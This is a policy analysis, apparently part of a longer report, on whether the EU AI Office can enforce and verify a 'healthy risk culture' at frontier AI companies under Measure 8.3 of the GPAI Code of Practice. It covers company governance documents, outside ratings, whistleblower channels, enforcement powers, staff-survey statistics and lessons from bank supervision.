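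Anthropic's rules for its Risk Reports give employees a more concrete way to challenge its decisions. Every three to six months, the company assesses the dangers of its models in one of these reports and explains why it decided to keep developing and releasing them. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, at least 200 employees receive the final report without redactions, and all staff with regular clearance receive a version with minimal redactions. The company also asks for internal criticism of each draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision, but objections they overrule can still reach others. The two must pass the criticism on to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects some of the directors.

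The third indicator, on the independence of risk staff, has received less attention. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant decisions on models and oversees the resources for implementing the policy. The list of the officer's duties does not bar them from also working on research or products. The policy is much stricter about outside reviewers of Risk Reports, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with anyone there.

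The fourth indicator is an anonymous staff survey. OpenAI's two documents and the governance section of Anthropic's policy do not mention one, though the companies may run such surveys without publishing them. The omission is a serious gap for outsiders, because the survey comes closer than any other indicator to measuring what employees think.

For its one planned outside check, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether the company followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so it could show that the company investigated a report, but not that the conclusion was right.

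### Outside ratings

The most detailed assessment of company texts is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), by researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. The researchers scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. For each company and criterion, they gave a percentage score, supporting quotations, their reasoning and suggestions for improvement.

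Three of the criteria concern culture: the tone leaders set, the company's risk culture, and whether staff can speak up. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. NVIDIA had the highest score, 75%, although it has not signed the Code.

Companies scored low overall as well as on culture, with results ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic and a median of 18%. In risk governance, the part of the assessment that includes culture, the median was 20%. A company that matched the best score on each governance criterion would have reached 75%, which means some companies already had much stronger commitments on individual criteria.

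The results are also relevant to independence. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer, and only Anthropic described a similar position in detail. Cohere, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 mentioned a related role, but the other eight companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

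These scores are based on companies' documents, not their conduct. The researchers acknowledge that companies may not do what they have written, that the scoring involves subjective judgement, and that it measures whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could therefore score well with frightened staff or badly with an open culture, depending on its written framework. The ratings date from December 2025, and since then OpenAI has revised its whistleblower policy, Anthropic has rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has updated its framework.

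The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), part of its late 2025 index, compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI directly with the Code's governance provisions, including Measures 8.1 and 8.2. It lists no framework for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) covers reporting rules separately and notes that Alibaba, which has not signed the Code, has a code of ethics with a "no-retaliation" rule. Having such a rule therefore does little to distinguish signatories from other companies.

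### The AI Office's whistleblower channel

In late November 2025, the AI Office opened a whistleblower tool, which gives employees who do not trust their company's channels an official alternative. Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can use it as well as employees (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Former employees can too, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025).

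Whistleblowers can attach documents and follow the progress of their report through a secure inbox. The European Commission also has internal procedures to protect their identity. This confidentiality mattered most in the first eight months, before legal protection against retaliation began. Digital Watch reported that the Commission acknowledged this gap and pointed to the tool's strong encryption.

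People without a professional connection to a provider have to use a separate tool, the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool*. Complaints are not anonymous, because the tool requires a name and contact details. It also requires the country where the incident occurred and a detailed description of the alleged infringement.

The whistleblower tool allows anonymous communication, as the Code's chairs requested in July 2025. The chairs also asked for deadlines by which the AI Office must respond. In its description of the tool, the European Commission promises updates but sets no deadline for them.

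## Enforcement since August 2026, and whether a culture can be verified

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, a year after their duties began to apply. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to bring those models into compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute. Legislators designed the enforcement powers around models and documents, so applying them to a company's culture takes some work.

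### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office prefers to start with dialogue. On its AI Act Service Desk, a public information site, the European Commission calls its "technical compliance dialogues" with providers "a first tool of choice". The Commission may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough.

The mildest of these is a request for information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask for the documentation providers draw up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The provider's legal representatives or lawyers supply the answer. If the Commission asked whether engineers feel free to object to a release, it would therefore hear from management and lawyers.

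The AI Office may evaluate the model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. Before asking for access, it can open a "structured dialogue" about the provider's testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures" against systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page. A channel for reporting concerns would fit that description.

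*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedural rules for evaluations. The Commission may require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure, and may make the provider switch off logging that would track the evaluators. But the regulation contains no procedure for interviewing employees or inspecting offices. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, the Commission can do both, although an interviewee must consent.

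The Commission can also request changes. The European Commission's *Article 93* page lists three kinds:

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal with matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative;
- measures to mitigate risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
- restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model.

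The first item does not include Article 55, the legal basis for Measure 8.3. To make a company repair its culture, the Commission would probably have to evaluate a model first and then argue that the repair would mitigate a risk it had found. Alternatively, a company can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, which the Commission can then make binding. A promise to arrange an independent staff survey might become enforceable in this way.

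The European Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the company intentionally or negligently did one of four things: infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information or answered it misleadingly, ignored a requested measure, or refused access to a model. The company has at least 21 days to respond in writing to the preliminary findings, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

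### Why a weak culture is not a finable breach in itself

The Code is not part of the Act, so neglecting Measure 8.3 is not on that list. The Commission would have to connect a provider's risk culture to one of the listed failures.

Suppose a company's testers find that a new model gives real help with making a biological weapon. Their manager tells them to leave the finding out, and the company releases the model with an incomplete risk assessment. The incomplete assessment infringes Article 55. The company's culture explains the infringement and could help the Commission show negligence. If the testers had found nothing dangerous, the culture would have been just as bad, but the Commission would have had much less basis for a fine.

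Culture can still matter in supervision and fines. As the Future of Life Institute points out, the Commission has said in its guidelines for providers that it will focus on monitoring whether signatories adhere to the Code, so questions about Measure 8.3 are a normal part of supervision. The Commission can fine a company for a false answer to a formal request even when it cannot fine the underlying conduct. A company that reported a contented workforce and held back a survey showing the opposite could be fined for its answer. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine, though Article 101 leaves open whether a broken commitment should increase it.

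Measure 10.1 of the Code could supply some of the evidence about culture. Signatories keep track of the processes, measures and key decisions in their systemic risk work so that they can show the AI Office, on request, that they have followed the chapter. Minutes might show that a tester objected to a release and the company postponed it, or that an executive approved the release the next day without replying. However, the measure does not require companies to record every objection, and they have some room to decide which decisions are "key".

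### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information", on 24 August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

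Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, described the safety questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked companies how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. It sent these questions to only some providers because it had already been in close contact with others.

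The requests therefore touched on governance only slightly. How a company handles outside recommendations is some evidence of its willingness to hear criticism, but Virkkunen did not mention risk culture, staff surveys or whistleblowing in that interview. The choice of topics is understandable, since the requests followed a series of security incidents involving AI models, and stolen or escaped models were the more urgent problem.

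The Commission's tone hardened in the autumn. On 11 September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In November, the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

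That last question comes closer to Measure 8.3 than anything Virkkunen described in August. After an incident, a supervisor can ask who noticed the problem first, whom they told, and how long it took before someone acted. The answers would be better evidence about culture than a statement that the company values openness.

### The Commission's report on Commitment 8

On 28 October 2026, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a report on how to interpret the commitment that includes Measure 8.3. The report covers the commitment's three measures but concentrates on Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It offers priorities for implementing each measure, but a detailed checklist only for Measure 8.1.

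The analysis uses the standard methods of interpretation in EU law, which are based on the ordinary meaning, context, and purpose of the words. It also considers proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a provision should have some practical effect. It then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries.

One could dispute this emphasis, since Measure 8.1 was already much more definite than Measure 8.3. But a checklist suits an organisation chart better than a culture, because a company given a checklist for openness might complete it without becoming more open.

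Even without a checklist, the legal methods narrow the question somewhat. *Effet utile* counts against reading Measure 8.3 as only an aspiration, because a signatory that did nothing would then comply. Proportionality makes it harder to justify demanding all seven indicators from a small developer. The chapter's purpose, assessing and mitigating systemic risk, suggests a focus on the staff who test models and decide on releases. The European Commission also links the second half of Measure 8.3, about a "reasoned and balanced approach" to risk, to the people who hold responsibilities under the other two measures. The AI Office could reasonably start with these people.

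The report's legal weight is uncertain. Signatories recognise in recital (i) that they should interpret the chapter in line with AI Office guidance on the Act, but a report organised around a research question may not count as guidance.

### Why outsiders may be unable to check a culture

The main objection to Measure 8.3 is that outsiders cannot tell whether a company has complied. "Healthy risk culture" has no definition, so two careful assessors could disagree about the same company. The seven indicators are optional, so a company can choose the ones on which it does well.

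The company also produces most of the evidence, since it writes the survey, keeps the log of reports and drafts the policy. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) similarly complains that the Code in general identifies the stages at which companies must disclose information but leaves them to define what is relevant. The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three AI policy organisations, argued in an open letter to EU leaders (summarised by Uuk) that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to check them. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds "limited visibility" into how providers escalate and respond to worrying results about biological risks.

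These critics were mostly concerned with model evaluations and safety decisions, and none was writing specifically about Measure 8.3. But their argument applies even more strongly to it, because an outside laboratory can repeat a model evaluation but not a conversation between an engineer and a manager.

Company statements are particularly weak evidence. When Stelling and colleagues rated safety frameworks, they gave xAI 50% in one part of their assessment of risk culture for writing that it "seriously considers safety and security", which any company could write.

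Numbers from reporting channels have a different problem, because the same number can have opposite explanations. If a company receives two reports in a year, its staff may have had few concerns, or they may have been afraid to raise them. A jump from two to forty could mean that the models have become more dangerous or that people have started to trust the channel. The KPIs that the drafters dropped in March 2025 would have given the AI Office a record of reports and response times, but not the number of concerns that people kept to themselves. A target would make the numbers less reliable, since a company could discourage reports to stay under a maximum or solicit trivial ones to reach a minimum.

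### A survey in which 80% feel comfortable

The anonymous staff survey in the fourth indicator is meant to reach people who stay silent, but it can miss many of them. Imagine that 800 of a company's 2,000 employees answer, and 640 of those say they feel comfortable raising concerns about systemic risk. The company would report 80%, even though 1,200 employees did not answer.

The other 1,200 employees did not answer. If none of them feels comfortable, the true figure is 640 out of 2,000, or 32%. If all of them do, it is 1,840 out of 2,000, or 92%. In general, the share for the whole company is 32% plus 0.6 times the share among those who did not answer:

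| Comfortable among the 1,200 who did not answer | Comfortable in the whole company |
|---|---|
| 0% | 32% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 92% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the reported 80% is right only if the employees who did not answer feel the same as those who did. They may not, because people who are afraid to speak up may also distrust a survey that their employer calls anonymous. The usual margin of error, about three percentage points for 800 answers, does not account for this, since it assumes that the respondents are a random sample. A higher response rate would narrow the range of possible results. With 1,800 answers and the same 80% result, the true figure would have to lie between 72% and 82%.

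Averages can also hide the answers of the people who matter most. Suppose that 40 of the 800 respondents work on the safety team, and that only 10 of them feel comfortable, compared with 630 of the other 760. The company still reports 80% (640 of 800), although three-quarters of its safety team is uneasy. If all 40 had felt comfortable, the result would have been 84%, a difference that a supervisor would hardly notice.

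The AI Office could ask for survey response rates and results by team. This would work for a team of 40, but in a team of five, managers could guess who had complained. A company could instead give the breakdown to an independent survey firm or to the AI Office and keep it from managers. The AI Office could also use Article 91 to ask for the exact questions and earlier results, since a fall from 80% to 60% on an unchanged question is informative even if neither figure is exact.

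### What an outsider could check

The AI Office can check some of the indicators through documents. It can read a whistleblower policy, see whether staff received it this year, and find out whether a bonus scheme rewards early releases. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) collects similar items from the American guidance that the third draft of the Code would have accepted as proof of a healthy culture. They include policies that promote "effective challenge" of decisions, for example through model audits, and policies that involve legal, compliance and risk staff from the start of design.

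Documents about actual decisions are more useful than policies, which show only that a company has them. The AI Office could choose several releases itself and ask for the objections to each, the replies, and any later change in the objectors' jobs. If a company did not know which releases the AI Office would choose, it would have difficulty preparing a flattering answer in advance. But staff who know that a regulator may read their messages might put fewer objections in writing.

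Talking to staff would help with this. The AI Office can ask to speak with them during a dialogue, but Articles 91 and 92 do not expressly empower it to summon an engineer. If the company selects the interviewees, it is unlikely to choose its unhappiest employees. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside AI companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has committed the company to embedded outside evaluators. Such evaluators would be there to study models, but they would also see how staff respond to bad news.

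Whistleblowers can contradict a company directly. One leaked survey or email could show that the company gave the AI Office a misleading answer, which is a ground for a fine. The AI Office's anonymous channel makes such disclosures more likely than they were when the Code appeared. But whistleblowing works worst where staff are most frightened, so the AI Office can't take a lack of reports as evidence of a healthy culture.

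### What bank supervisors do, and whether it works

Bank supervisors have dealt with the same problem for more than a decade. De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), the Dutch central bank, began examining behaviour and culture at financial institutions around 2011, with a team that includes organisational psychologists. The team reads documents, surveys and interviews staff, and sits in on board meetings to watch how directors handle disagreement. It then discusses the patterns it considers risky with the board. No single source is conclusive, but a board that claims to welcome challenge will find that claim harder to defend if staff describe the opposite and the observers hear no challenge.

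This shows that an outside authority can form an informed judgement about culture. Much less public evidence shows that such judgements help prevent failures. In 2018 ING, the largest Dutch bank, agreed to pay €775 million to settle a criminal case over its failure to prevent money laundering between 2010 and 2016, a period that overlaps with DNB's early work on culture. One case does not prove that the method fails, since other banks might have done worse without it. A fair test would compare banks that supervisors examined with similar banks they did not. This is difficult because supervisors tend to pick the banks that worry them, and serious failures are rare.

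An Australian example is closer to the Code in form. Insurers there subscribe to an industry code that commits them to a culture of honesty and fairness. *Living the Code*, published by the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, describes an inquiry that confirmed investigators' concerns about whether subscribers' compliance frameworks were adequate. These frameworks, which were supposed to support the insurers' promises, are easier to inspect than the culture itself.

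The AI Office has one advantage over a bank supervisor because it has few companies to watch. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute site, the Code's chairs assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties, which is few enough for repeated contact with each. But the chairs also thought the AI Office was badly understaffed in July 2025, and they wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They asked for world-class technical experts, whereas DNB's method also depends on psychologists and on supervisors who know how to question a board.
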